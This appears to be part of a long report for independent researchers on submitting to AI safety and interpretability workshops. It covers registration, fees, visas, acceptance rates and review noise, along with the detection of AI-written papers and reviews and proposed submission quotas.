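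According to Arditi and colleagues, the chairs of the 2026 interpretability workshop ran two automatic checks for AI-written papers before review. One used Pangram, which detects AI-written text, to flag abstracts. The other searched every bibliography for invented references. A chair then looked at each flagged paper, and the chairs desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions.

They rejected a paper at this stage only if its abstract was incomprehensible or it had egregious invented citations. Using AI to write a clear abstract was therefore not grounds for desk rejection. This rule is fairer than relying on the detector alone, which measures writing style and cannot show who did the research. It also protects authors who use AI to improve their English.

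As a stronger deterrent, Arditi and colleagues suggest that a venue could publish authors' names on every submission after review, including the rejected ones, as ICLR's main conference already does. This would probably make people more careful, but it would be hardest on beginners, because one public rejection may be most of their record.

Workshops could also limit the number of papers per author. A comment under the same article describes a new quota at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Someone who writes alone may submit two papers a year, or four if they are also an active reviewer or editor there. Authors with many co-authors may submit more. No workshop in the table has announced such a quota, and copying the journal's formula would mostly restrict people who work alone.

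### OpenReview accounts

Authors without an institutional e-mail address may wait up to two weeks for an OpenReview account, which can prevent them from submitting. The 2024 interpretability workshop's organisers told these authors to register by 14 May for a deadline of 29 May. Submissions opened only on 12 May, so anyone who waited until then had two days to register.

Unaffiliated authors had just as little time the following year. The organisers announced on 5 August 2025 that submissions were open, with a deadline of 22 August. An unaffiliated author had to register by 8 August to allow two weeks for moderation. The final reminder went out on 21 August, far too late for most of them.

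The 2024 organisers gave a .edu address as their example of an institutional one, so a new nonprofit's domain may not qualify. The delay affects new profiles, so the simplest solution is to open an account before there is a paper to submit.

### The duty to review

The organisers of Pluralistic Alignment received so many submissions that they adopted what they call the ICML policy, which requires at least one author of each paper to agree to review for the workshop. A researcher working alone has to take on this job, while a team can give it to its most experienced member.

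The workshop promised at least three reviews per paper, so if each paper supplied one reviewer and nobody else volunteered, each reviewer would have to write at least three. Reviewers had at most two weeks, between the submission deadline on 8 May and the decisions on 22 May. Reviewing is useful practice for newcomers, but they may have to judge papers in a field they have only just entered.

Breaking the rules for reviewers can get a reviewer's own paper rejected. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that ICML desk-rejected 497 main-conference papers because 398 reviewers had broken rules on using language models. These reviewers owed reviews in return for their submissions and had explicitly accepted the rules. One set of rules banned language models entirely, while the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the review. Pluralistic Alignment's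 organisers mention only the duty to review, not these penalties, but a solo author would be wise to check which rules apply before pasting a paper into a chatbot.

The other workshops ask for less. In 2025 the interpretability organisers asked first authors to help but did not require it. AI4GOOD relied on 237 volunteers and offered awards to the best.

### Registration fees and financial aid

Submitting to these workshops is much cheaper than attending them. Attendees can save money by skipping the main conference. ICML sells workshop registration separately, and the 2024 interpretability workshop required only that. ICLR sold single-day workshop passes in 2026. A one-day pass may make attendance affordable for a researcher who can't pay for a full week, but it doesn't reduce the airfare.

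The registration fee depends on who is paying, and someone from a small safety nonprofit could apparently count as an academic at NeurIPS and as industry at ICML. NeurIPS (2024) offered its academic rate when a university or nonprofit research institute paid the attendee's expenses, while ICML (2025) charged the industrial rate when a company or "other non-academic institution" reimbursed the attendee.

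Under the current rule in NeurIPS's *View registration*, the non-academic rate also applies only to people whose expenses are reimbursed by a company or non-academic institution, which doesn't describe someone spending their own savings. Recent graduates may pay less at ICLR, which gives the student rate to anyone who was a student when they submitted an accepted workshop paper.

Financial aid covers only part of the cost. ICML (2026) offered successful applicants registration and seven nights in a hotel, but no money for travel. It also offered free virtual registration. Volunteers could get their registration fee back by working two shifts of about four hours each, but had to find their own accommodation.

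ICML's aid applications closed on 18 May, before any of its three workshops in the table had announced decisions. Pluralistic Alignment announced its decisions on 22 May, AI4GOOD on 1 June and the interpretability workshop on 12 June. The AI4GOOD organisers therefore told everyone to apply for aid without waiting, and said that a workshop acceptance was very unlikely to make a difference. ICLR handled this better by requiring all its workshops to announce decisions by 1 March, partly to help authors applying for aid.

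Independent researchers may not get priority for funding to attend NeurIPS. NeurIPS (2025) favored students and postdocs with less than two years' experience who had conference papers. It would consider financial hardship and first-time attendance if money was left over.

Some workshops raise money themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, paid for travel support at AI4GOOD for researchers with papers on that subject. AI4GOOD also had a general travel fund for under-represented groups. The organisers told applicants who got no help to look elsewhere.

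### Getting a place and a visa

A popular conference can sell out before workshop authors know whether to go. In May, ICML (2026) capped attendance at its main conference and expected it to sell out. Workshops had a separate cap and were not yet near it. But the early price ended on 24 May, and refunds ended on 15 June. Authors at the interpretability workshop who registered early to save money had three days to cancel for a refund after the workshop announced its decisions.

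NeurIPS has tried to solve this by reserving places. Under the plan NeurIPS (2026) announced, each accepted workshop paper comes with one reserved registration, which co-authors cannot share. The other authors must compete with the general public or join a waiting list. NeurIPS guarantees the reserved place only if the workshop organisers upload their accepted papers by the deadline.

The reserved place is valid only at the site where the workshop meets. The two workshops closest in topic to an interpretability paper are in Sydney and Atlanta, not Paris, so an author in Europe who chooses a workshop for its reviewers may have to pay for a much longer flight.

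The timing is harder for authors who need a visa. ICML issues invitation letters only to people who have registered. An author who waited for the interpretability workshop's decision on 12 June had four weeks to register, get the letter and obtain a visa before the meeting on 10 July. ICML advised people to start as soon as possible, and gave a later cancellation deadline to those who applied for a visa in time. ICLR promised refunds to people who applied for a visa before 14 March and were refused or got no answer. Its trustworthy AI workshop notified authors on 28 February, so they had two weeks to apply.

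Some authors can take part without travelling. AI4GOOD let authors present posters remotely, but anyone chosen for a talk had to come to Seoul. ICLR asked organisers to make allowances in exceptional cases such as visa problems, for example by displaying an absent author's poster or putting a recorded talk online. A remote author still gets the acceptance and reviews, but misses most of the chance conversations at the posters, which may matter more to someone without colleagues.

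## How many submissions are accepted

Organisers of safety workshops usually list the papers they accepted, but many don't publish the number of submissions, which is needed to calculate an acceptance rate. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has the most complete record. In 2024 it was much easier to get into than ICML's main conference. Whether that was still true in 2026 depends partly on whether virtual posters count as acceptances.

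### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024 to 2026

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML received 143 submissions, according to *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026). The workshop's ICML page lists 93 accepted papers, an acceptance rate of 65%. Five of those papers, or 3.5% of submissions, won a prize or an honorable mention.

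For the 2025 edition, Arditi and colleagues give 320 submissions but no number of accepted papers, so its rate is unknown.

The 2026 edition received 801 submissions, and its rate depends on what one counts:

- About 200 papers got a place in the poster hall, which is 25% of all submissions.
- The chairs desk-rejected 59 papers, so reviewers saw 742. The 200 places are 27% of those.
- A participant recalled an acceptance rate of 44% from the notification e-mail. This figure is unconfirmed. It would mean about 350 accepted papers if the organisers divided by all 801 submissions, or about 325 if they divided by the 742, with virtual posters included in both cases.

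All three rates could be correct. The first two are relevant to someone deciding whether to save up for a flight to Seoul. The 27% is the better guide for a careful author, who had little reason to fear a desk rejection. The 44% is relevant to someone who mainly wants the acceptance and the reviews, but they shouldn't rely on it until the organisers publish their own number.

Between 2024 and 2026, submissions grew by a factor of 5.6, while in-person places for papers only about doubled, from 93 to 200. These places would have become much harder to get even if reviewers' standards had not changed.

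Single-author papers account for more than a quarter of the growth in submissions. Arditi and colleagues report that they rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, or from roughly 13 papers to roughly 200. The share of submissions whose first author had more than one paper in the same edition rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six. There were therefore fewer first authors than submissions, and for people who sent several papers, the chance of getting at least one accepted was higher than the acceptance rate per paper.

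### Why the 2026 workshop created virtual posters

Workshops usually decide whether a paper is good enough and whether there is room for it at the same time. The chairs of the 2026 interpretability workshop at ICML made these decisions separately. ICML had given the workshop a fixed number of poster places, and area chairs judged more papers good enough than would fit. Arditi and colleagues say they didn't want to reject the extra papers just for lack of space, so they accepted them as virtual posters.

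If the 44% is right, this decision raised the acceptance rate for the same submissions from 25% to 44%, and between 125 and 150 of the accepted papers had no space in the hall.

This suited authors who couldn't have travelled anyway, because they still got the acceptance and lost only an in-person poster they couldn't have presented. It was worse for authors who had hoped to meet other researchers in Seoul. On the opening day, ICML (2026) had 20,456 people registered in person and only 2,333 registered virtually. People in Seoul could presumably look at the virtual posters too, but they had 200 other posters in front of them, with the authors standing there.

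The virtual tier also makes the word "accepted" less informative. "Accepted at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML 2026" on a CV can mean either that the person got one of the scarce in-person places or that they had a virtual poster, so authors who presented in person have a reason to mention it. If other workshops add virtual posters, their acceptance rates will rise for reasons unrelated to the papers, which will make comparisons between years unreliable.

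### Comparison with ICML's main conference

ICML's fact sheet gives 24,661 submissions to the main conference in 2026 and 6,552 accepted papers, which is 26.6%. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) gives 23,918 submissions. *International Conference on Machine Learning*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, gives the same number of submissions and 6,352 accepted papers, which is also 26.6%. Perhaps the higher count includes a group of papers that the lower one leaves out.

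The same Wikipedia table lists ICML's 2024 acceptance rate as 30.5%, about half the workshop's 65% that year. In 2026, the workshop's acceptance rate for in-person places was almost the same as ICML's rate.

The workshop and the conference receive different kinds of papers from different people and judge them by different standards, so their acceptance rates don't show that the workshop has become as hard to get into as the conference.

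Length is the most obvious difference. The workshop's first two editions took four-page papers, half the length ICML allows. Its organisers have also invited work that a main conference would probably reject, such as coding tutorials and explanations of existing ideas. A researcher with one clean experiment may have a real chance at the workshop and almost none at ICML. Acceptance rates don't reflect this difference, because that researcher never submits to ICML and so isn't counted in its figures.

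The two groups of papers also overlap, because in 2026 the workshop welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted. These had passed a stricter review, so the workshop presumably took most of them. Suppose there were 80 (an invented number) and all of them got places in the hall. The other 721 submissions would then have competed for 120 places, with an acceptance rate of 17% rather than 25%. The published rate may therefore overstate the chances of a newcomer with a first draft.

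Resubmission affects the figures in the other direction. Main conferences count each submission separately, so one paper can add several rejections to the statistics before it is accepted. If a paper had an independent 26.6% chance at each of three conferences, its chance of getting into at least one would be about 60%. Real decisions are not independent, since a paper with a serious flaw is likely to be rejected everywhere. Still, a decent paper's chance of eventually getting into some main conference is well above the rate for one attempt.

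A better test would look at papers submitted to both venues and count how many the workshop accepted after ICML had rejected them. Without that data, the best evidence is the submission rules. The workshop asks for fewer pages than ICML (at least in its first two editions), less novelty and less finished results. It is very likely still easier to get into, but the acceptance rates can't show by how much.

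### Other safety workshops

BlackboxNLP, which is attached to a language-processing conference, is a useful comparison because it publishes proceedings. BlackboxNLP (2025) accepted 28 full papers and 26 non-archival abstracts, or 54 of 99 submissions (55%). The rate would be 58% if it included the three papers accepted for the shared task, a contest in which teams work on the same problem.

The organisers don't say how many of the 99 submissions were full papers, but at least 38% of full papers were accepted. That would be the rate if every rejected submission had been a full paper, with 28 accepted out of 73. The track with formal proceedings was therefore less selective than ICML's main conference, which accepted 27% that year.

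| Venue | Submissions | Accepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability, 2024 | 143 | 93 | 65% | Arditi and colleagues; ICML |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, 2025 | 320 | Unknown | Unknown | Arditi and colleagues |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, 2026, in person | 801 | About 200 | 25% | Arditi and colleagues |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, 2026, with virtual posters | 801 | About 350 | 44%, unconfirmed | A participant's recollection |
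| BlackboxNLP 2025, papers and abstracts | 99 | 54 | 55% | BlackboxNLP |
| ICML main conference, 2024 | 9,653 | 2,944 | 30.5% | *International Conference on Machine Learning* |
| ICML main conference, 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% | *International Conference on Machine Learning* |
| ICML main conference, 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% | ICML |

For most other safety workshops, at most one of the two numbers needed for an acceptance rate is available. CSER counted 29 papers at the December 2016 edition of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, and Safe ML accepted 35 in 2019, but there is no submission total for either. Neither number is confirmed for the 2022 ML Safety Workshop. Its acceptance rate would be useful because the $100,000 in prizes must have attracted papers from people who would not otherwise have submitted to a safety workshop, and the rate would show how the organisers dealt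 with them.

SoLaR is no better documented. The programme at the top of its *List of accepted papers* for 2024 had six contributed talks of ten minutes each, but an author's chance of getting one can't be worked out without knowing how many people applied.

The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, held at ICML in 2025, lists its accepted posters under numbers that start 1, 8, 13, 16. Estimating total submissions from the highest number would be little more than a guess, because these may be submission numbers, but the gaps could also come from dividing the posters between sessions.

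Adding up such lists across workshops would count some papers twice. Weiqiu You, Anton Xue and colleagues presented "Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains" at an interpretability workshop at ICML 2025, and a paper with the same title was among the non-archival abstracts at BlackboxNLP that November. Both workshops allow this overlap.

This report confirms an acceptance rate for only one workshop at the three conferences, and only for one year, which limits any general claim about safety workshops. That workshop was the first edition of a series on a fashionable subject, and an established workshop on robustness or governance could easily have a different rate.

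### Why an acceptance rate does not measure quality

A low acceptance rate is not necessarily a sign of good papers, though people often treat it as one, because the rate also depends on the papers a venue rejects. The 2024 interpretability workshop accepted 93 papers, 65% of its submissions. If it had received another 200 papers and reviewers had rejected them all as poor, it would have accepted the same 93 papers, but its rate would have been 27%.

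A low rate can even go with a worse programme. Here are two invented workshops that receive the same number of good papers:

| | Workshop A | Workshop B |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers submitted | 60 | 60 |
| Weak papers submitted | 40 | 340 |
| Good papers accepted | 60 | 50 |
| Weak papers accepted | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptance rate | 65% | 25% |
| Weak papers among those accepted | 8% | 50% |

Half of the papers Workshop B accepts are weak, even though it looks much more selective than Workshop A. Its reviewers reject weak papers at nearly the same rate as A's (85% against 88%), but B receives so many that the remaining 15% fill half the programme. B also rejects ten good papers, while A rejects none.

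Something like this may have happened to the interpretability workshop, since its chairs complain of many low-effort submissions written largely by AI. The fall in its acceptance rate from 65% could be because most of the new submissions since 2024 were weak, in which case a good paper's chances have changed little, or because the field has gained many capable people, in which case a good paper faces more competition.

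For the same reason, acceptance rates are a poor guide to any one author's chances. The chance is probably higher than 25% or 44% for a clear, honest paper that fits the call, and lower for a confused one.

Readers can learn somewhat more from a spotlight or prize at a workshop or conference than from an acceptance, because organisers choose these papers from those already accepted. At ICML's main conference, spotlights are in the top 2.2% of submissions, according to Heidelberg University. At a workshop, readers still have to trust the people who award the spotlight or prize.

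### Whether interpretability needs its own conference

The growth in submissions led to an argument over whether mechanistic interpretability should leave the big conferences and start its own. Arditi and colleagues calculate that two more doublings would bring the workshop to about 3,200 submissions, roughly what ICLR received in 2022, and say it would then be operating at the scale of a small conference. Submissions have more than doubled at each edition so far, so this could take just two more editions.

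The best reason for the workshop to leave its host conference is space. A workshop gets whatever room the host can spare, and 200 places would be enough for only 6% of 3,200 papers. A separate conference could rent a hall of the right size. It would also be sure to take place, whereas the workshop has to win a slot each time and is not on the NeurIPS list for this December. A conference could also publish proceedings, which would let interpretability specialists decide which papers count as formal publications in their field.

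A new conference would not ease the shortage of reviewers. The NeurIPS target for workshop reviewing works out to one reviewer per paper. At that rate, 3,200 interpretability papers would need 3,200 reviewers, whether at a new conference or an ICML workshop. Many of the available reviewers would be the newcomers who wrote the papers.

The field would also lose some of its audience by leaving. According to the proposal for the 2026 workshop, on ICML's site, interpretability is relevant to many subjects at the conference because anyone who has trained a neural network has probably wondered how it works. Such people may walk into a workshop at a conference they are already attending, but few would fly to a separate meeting. The main conferences also take interpretability seriously. In 2026, ICML gave a spotlight to Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak for a fast method of interpreting transformers.

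One less drastic option than a new conference is a track, a section of the main conference for papers on one subject. Language-processing researchers added one for interpretability and analysis. Wiegreffe (2024), in a timeline of the field, dates the first BlackboxNLP workshop to November 2018 and the first such track at one of the main computational-linguistics conferences to July 2020, less than two years later. The workshop continued alongside the track and held its eighth edition in 2025, so the track evidently didn't make it redundant.

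Researchers can also meet locally. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, or NEMI (2025), held its second meeting at Northeastern University in Boston in August 2025 and had its own list of accepted posters. Such a meeting offers people nearby much of what a conference workshop does without the airfare or the wait for a conference slot, though it probably carries less weight on a CV because it lacks a famous conference's name.

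Another possibility is to split the subject into several narrower workshops, each with its own room. NeurIPS 2026 has in effect done this, with one workshop on interpretability as a science and another on using it for discovery. Such a split is hard to plan for, though. Neu and Paquette compared ICML proposals on similar topics with each other, so several teams from one field might compete for a single slot.

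One commenter under the chairs' article suggested instead creating separate venues for safety research done with heavy AI assistance. This would take some of the load off the existing workshops, but only if authors were willing to label their work that way. When the chairs asked authors for permission to show their heavily AI-written abstracts as examples, nearly all refused.

For independent researchers, the best outcome is probably a track at the main conferences alongside the workshop. A separate conference with proceedings would give them a formal publication judged by specialists, but it would add another trip to pay for. It would also be a worse place for early drafts if every accepted paper became archival, though it could avoid this by offering a non-archival track for abstracts, as BlackboxNLP does.

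## How well workshop review separates strong papers from weak ones

Nobody has an independent measure of how good workshop papers are, so nobody can count how often reviewers judge them correctly, and the evidence is indirect. The chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop checked how their reviewers treated papers that seem to be written by AI. A company sent AI-written papers to another workshop to see whether they would pass review. NeurIPS has twice asked two committees to judge the same papers, but only at the main conference.

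### AI-written papers at the interpretability workshop

After the 2026 workshop, Arditi and colleagues ran every submission and review from all three editions through the AI-text detector Pangram. Pangram splits a text into chunks and estimates the probability that each one is AI-written. The chairs flagged chunks above 0.75 and used the percentage of flagged chunks as a paper's AI score.

The papers that reviewers liked best were mostly written by humans. Over 90% of the spotlight papers had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. AI-detection scores rose steadily from the spotlights down to the rejected and desk-rejected papers. Heavily AI-written papers were accepted much less often than the others, so on average reviewers were not misled by fluent AI prose.

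This is weaker evidence of good reviewing than it looks. The chairs used Pangram to choose which abstracts to consider for desk rejection, so the desk-rejected papers were bound to score high on it. Reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like a chatbot, regardless of the research's quality. But some of these papers were clearly bad. The chairs, who are specialists in the field, say they often read an abstract three times and still did not understand its claim.

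Single-author papers, whose share of submissions has grown a lot since 2024, had more flagged text than average, as did papers by people who were first author on several submissions. The reasons may differ. Someone working alone has no co-author to help with the writing and may use a language model for that, while someone who submits six papers to one workshop is more likely to have generated much of the research as well.

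### AI-written reviews

In 2024, almost every review at the workshop appeared to be human-written. By 2026, half had at least one passage flagged as AI-generated, and 17% were flagged throughout. The main conferences have the same problem. Pangram (2025) classed 21% of about 70,000 ICLR reviews as AI-generated, although this figure and the workshop's 17% may be based on slightly different counting rules.

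If 17% of reviews are AI-written and they are spread at random, with three reviews per paper, about 43% of papers get at least one. This affects the results because AI-written reviews give AI-written papers higher scores than human-written reviews do. To measure this, the chairs counted a review as AI-written or human-written only if all its chunks were classified the same way, and a paper only if at least three quarters of its chunks were. Heavily AI-written papers got a mean recommendation of 3.82 in AI-written reviews and 3.08 in human-written ones.

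Those averages come from different sets of papers, so the AI-written reviews might have gone to better papers. To check, the chairs looked at 24 heavily AI-written papers that each had at least one review of each kind. On the same paper, the AI-written reviews' recommendation scores were 1.38 points higher on average, and all four component ratings were higher too. With three reviews per paper, raising one score by 1.38 points raises the average by almost half a point, which could get a borderline paper accepted.

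Twenty-four papers is a small sample, and the cause of the gap is unclear. Language models may give higher scores to prose like their own, or they may score every paper generously. Human reviewers may also be harsher on text they suspect is machine-written. A paired comparison on human-written papers would help separate these explanations, because a model that scores every paper generously would produce a similar gap there.

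### How far to trust the detector

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, donated the credits for the analysis, and his company benefits when people believe that AI-written papers are common and that its product can detect them. This is a reason to look at independent tests, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track tested Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, before using it to reject submissions. They ran it on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference held before ChatGPT existed (NeurIPS, 2026). It did not flag half or more of the text in any of them. With a sample this size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%, but is unlikely to be much higher. Audits by the company and by outsiders found rates below 0.1%.

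The track chairs also took short passages from ten of the old papers and had a language model alter them in various ways. Pangram never flagged passages that the model had only proofread or lightly copy-edited, but it did flag passages that the model had written from a one-sentence plan. When the model completed a human's passage, Pangram never flagged the result if the model had written 20% or less of it. An author who only asks a chatbot to fix their grammar therefore probably won't be flagged, though ten passages are too few to be sure.

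The percentages depend heavily on how the text is divided. With Pangram's default chunks of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the position papers had at least 90% of their text flagged. For the same papers, the figure fell to 12.7% with chunks of about 100 words. Comparisons between groups of papers processed in the same way, such as spotlights and rejections, are more reliable than any single percentage.

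More basically, Pangram measures only writing style. Suppose one researcher spends three months on careful experiments and then has a chatbot draft the paper because English is her third language. Another has an AI agent do all the work in an afternoon and rewrites the text himself. Pangram would probably flag only the first paper.

### Papers that AI systems wrote for ICLR workshops

A more direct test is to submit papers known to be AI-written. In 2025 the company Sakana AI did this with academic partners in Canada and Britain. They gave their program, The AI Scientist-v2, a broad topic, and it proposed a hypothesis, wrote and ran the experiment code, analysed the data and wrote the whole paper.

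The team submitted three of these papers to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop on the practical limitations of deep learning. It welcomes negative results, as the interpretability workshop does, but it is not a safety workshop. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment and that a university ethics board approved it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written but not which ones.

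One of the three papers reported a failed attempt to make neural networks better at combining familiar parts in new ways. It got scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell below the acceptance threshold.

The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that passed review, so the organisers never made a final decision. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, the organisers confirmed that they would probably have accepted the paper.

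The team read through the program's output and submitted the three papers they considered best, allowing for some variety, so the program's usual success rate could be much lower than one in three. The team also reviewed the three papers as if for ICLR's main conference and concluded that none was good enough. One paper wrongly credited a well-known type of network from 1997 to a textbook author writing in 2016.

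The threshold was also fairly low. Sakana AI puts acceptance rates at workshops like this one at 60% to 70%, so a paper only slightly above the median would pass comfortably. The reviewers didn't obviously make a mistake, since the team thought the papers had interesting, preliminary ideas, which is roughly what workshop organizers look for. But the result does mean that workshop acceptance doesn't guarantee that a person designed the experiments or checked the references.

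The program relied on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. Current models are far more capable, so the same test would probably produce more acceptances today. The team has since published the work in *Nature*. In announcing the article, Sakana AI listed the system's remaining faults, including naive ideas, weak methods, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures.

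The Autoscience Institute made an earlier, weaker claim on 3 March 2025, when it announced that several papers by its AI agent, Carl, had been accepted (R&D World, 2025). These are probably the partly AI-written papers that Sakana AI attributes to a rival group. People wrote their related-work sections, polished the language and corrected the citations. The papers went to ICLR's Tiny Papers track, which has lower requirements than most workshops because it is meant to be inclusive. The track accepted them even though reviewers on average recommended rejection.

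That case is more worrying for newcomers because it involved a track meant for them. The following year, ICLR barred AI-generated papers from its workshops' short tracks.

### How often two committees agree

Peer review in machine learning is noisy even without AI-written text. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its main-conference submissions to two independent committees and compared their decisions.

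*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) covers the 2021 experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. They disagreed on 23% of them. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, much as in 2014.

The two figures describe the same result, though the second sounds far worse. Each committee accepted about 100 of the 203 disputed papers, plus about 100 that the other committee also accepted. Both rejected the remaining 580 or so, so most of their agreement was about what to reject. If each committee had picked 200 papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35% of the papers, and only 23% of each list would have appeared on the other. The real committees did better than chance, but not by a huge margin.

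The choice of spotlights and orals was the most arbitrary part of the review process, so a spotlight at a main conference is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than you would expect from its rarity. The same may be true at workshops.

The 2014 NeurIPS experiment's organisers later compared reviewers' scores with citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, and advised the field to rely less on top-conference publications when judging individual researchers.

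Reviewers disagree partly because their tastes differ. ICLR notes in its explanation of its 2027 rules that reviewers judge both whether a paper's claims are correct and whether they are significant. Correctness is mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work. Significance is a matter of taste, and two careful reviewers may never agree on it.

### What nobody has measured for workshops

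No workshop appears to have repeated the two-committee experiment, but the NeurIPS results allow a rough estimate. The table's estimates are based on the assumptions that workshop committees are exactly as noisy as those at NeurIPS in 2021 and that their scores follow a bell curve. The acceptance rates for 2024 and 2026 are from the interpretability workshop, and the 44% figure is unconfirmed.

| Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that a second committee would reject | The same, if both committees chose at random |
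|---|---|---|
| 23% (NeurIPS 2021 experiment) | 50% | 77% |
| 25% (2026, in-person posters) | 49% | 75% |
| 44% (2026, with virtual posters) | 35% | 56% |
| 65% (2024) | 22% | 35% |

A workshop with a high acceptance rate has a more stable list of accepted papers simply because it accepts more of the papers near the middle. As the workshop became more selective, luck probably came to matter more in which papers were accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* also concludes that greater selectivity would make decisions at NeurIPS more arbitrary.

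Workshop reviews may be more or less noisy than reviews for the main NeurIPS conference. Workshop reviewers have less time, some papers get only two reviews, and reviewers have little or no discussion with authors. But they usually know the subject well, and they have less reason to disagree about significance when a workshop welcomes replications and modest results.

A large workshop could measure how often two review committees disagree with fairly little extra reviewing. If the interpretability workshop had sent 80 of its 801 submissions to a second set of three reviewers, it would have needed about 240 more reviews. It could then have measured the disagreement rate to within about nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell whether the committees were doing much better than chance.

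Consistency is only a partial test of review, because two committees can agree and both be wrong. Researchers could test review more fully by inserting known errors into papers, with the authors' permission, and counting how many the reviewers catch. They could also follow rejected workshop papers for several years to see whether those papers turn out worse than the accepted ones.

### Naming the authors of rejected papers

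Organisers and editors have proposed several ways to discourage low-effort submissions. One is to publish authors' names on rejected papers after review, as ICLR's main conference does. ICLR reasons that anyone who asks strangers to review a paper should be willing to have their name on it. Arditi and colleagues also raise the possibility of publishing the results of automated checks, such as detector scores and suspected false references, so that people who repeatedly submit poor work become publicly known for it.

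Publishing names is hardest on beginners, and people may stop sending unfinished work to the workshops that ask for it. Publishing detector scores would be worse, because false positives, even if rare, would stay next to people's names for years.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has a gentler rule, which keeps rejected papers public but lets authors choose whether to reveal their names, according to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. Authors who reveal their names cannot submit a revised version. The option to stay anonymous protects honest beginners, but it also protects careless authors, who will presumably use it. A workshop could instead name authors only when their papers contain blatantly invented references, which an honest author can easily avoid.

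### Submission quotas

TMLR limits how much each person may submit in a year. The simplest quota counts every paper as one against each author, but this treats a solo paper and a paper by nine people alike. Dividing that count equally among the authors lets people submit far more by adding names.

Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, looks for a rule between these two. He starts from a model of academic credit that earlier researchers checked against surveys. In this model, the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets 1/H(a) of the credit, where H(a) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a. For nine authors, H is about 2.83, so the lead author gets about 35%.

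A solo author could add eight friends who did nothing. If each paper counts as a ninth of a submission for each author, he can submit nine times as many papers and get 35% of the credit for each, for about 3.2 times as much credit in total. Adding names stops increasing his total credit only if each paper counts as at least 1/H(a) of a submission for each author. Shah therefore uses 1/H(a), plus an optional fixed amount for every author.

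TMLR uses a looser version of the rule. The journal chose the limits for solo authors and for teams of nine, and Shah's formula gives the rest. The table shows the limits for people whose papers all have the same number of authors:

| Authors per paper | Cost to each author, from a yearly budget of 2 | Papers per year | Papers per year for reviewers and editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
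| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |

These limits are generous enough to teams that researchers again benefit from adding names. In Shah's model of credit, someone who adds eight false co-authors to every paper can get about 59% more credit than by writing alone. TMLR requires every listed author to have made a substantial contribution, but that is hard to check.

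Two papers a year is probably enough for a careful solo researcher, but desk-rejected papers also count, so a beginner who misjudges the journal's scope loses half the year's allowance. For fellows, the problem is that every co-author must have enough allowance left. A mentor who isn't a reviewer and joins five three-person papers in a year can submit only four of them, and the fifth fellow has to wait or drop the mentor's name. Shah criticises fixed quotas for blocking junior co-authors in this way, but his own rule only makes the problem less common.

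ICLR's 2027 limit is aimed more directly at newcomers. Each person may submit at most one paper that has no author qualified to review. In 2026 about 20% of ICLR submissions had no qualified author, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. Conference staff desk-rejected a quarter of the group, and the rest were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. But ICLR also says many papers in the group were excellent.

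An independent researcher with one good paper loses nothing under this rule. Someone with two has to hold one back or find a qualified co-author, and ICLR admits this may tempt senior people to offer their names for work they didn't do. A separate limit of 20 papers applies to everyone but will affect very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026.

A workshop could set a much simpler quota of one paper per first author. At the interpretability workshop in 2026, about 152 papers came from people who were first author on more than one. A limit of one would have removed at least 76 of these, more than the chairs desk-rejected, without affecting newcomers who submitted a single paper. Some people would evade the limit by listing a friend as first author, but it would still be a reasonable place to start.

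### Screening for false references and AI-written text

Checking references is probably the fairest of these remedies. An invented citation is a factual error that anyone can verify, and authors can prevent it by looking up every paper they cite. The main drawback is the time it takes organisers. Software can mistake an obscure but real reference for an invented one, so a person has to check each reference it flags.

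Rejecting papers for AI-written text is riskier. The NeurIPS position paper track required people to do substantially all the writing. It desk-rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and asked for proof that another 123 had followed the policy. The interpretability workshop desk-rejected 7.4% on much narrower grounds.

The track's thresholds were also stricter for some people who work alone. Authors could normally appeal if their paper had a Pangram score between 80% and 90%, but the chairs rejected such a paper without an appeal if its author had submitted several solo papers. The chairs considered a large number of solo papers suspicious, and the interpretability workshop's figures give that some support. But an independent researcher who has no colleagues and wrote two papers with a lot of AI help would lose the right to explain how they were written.

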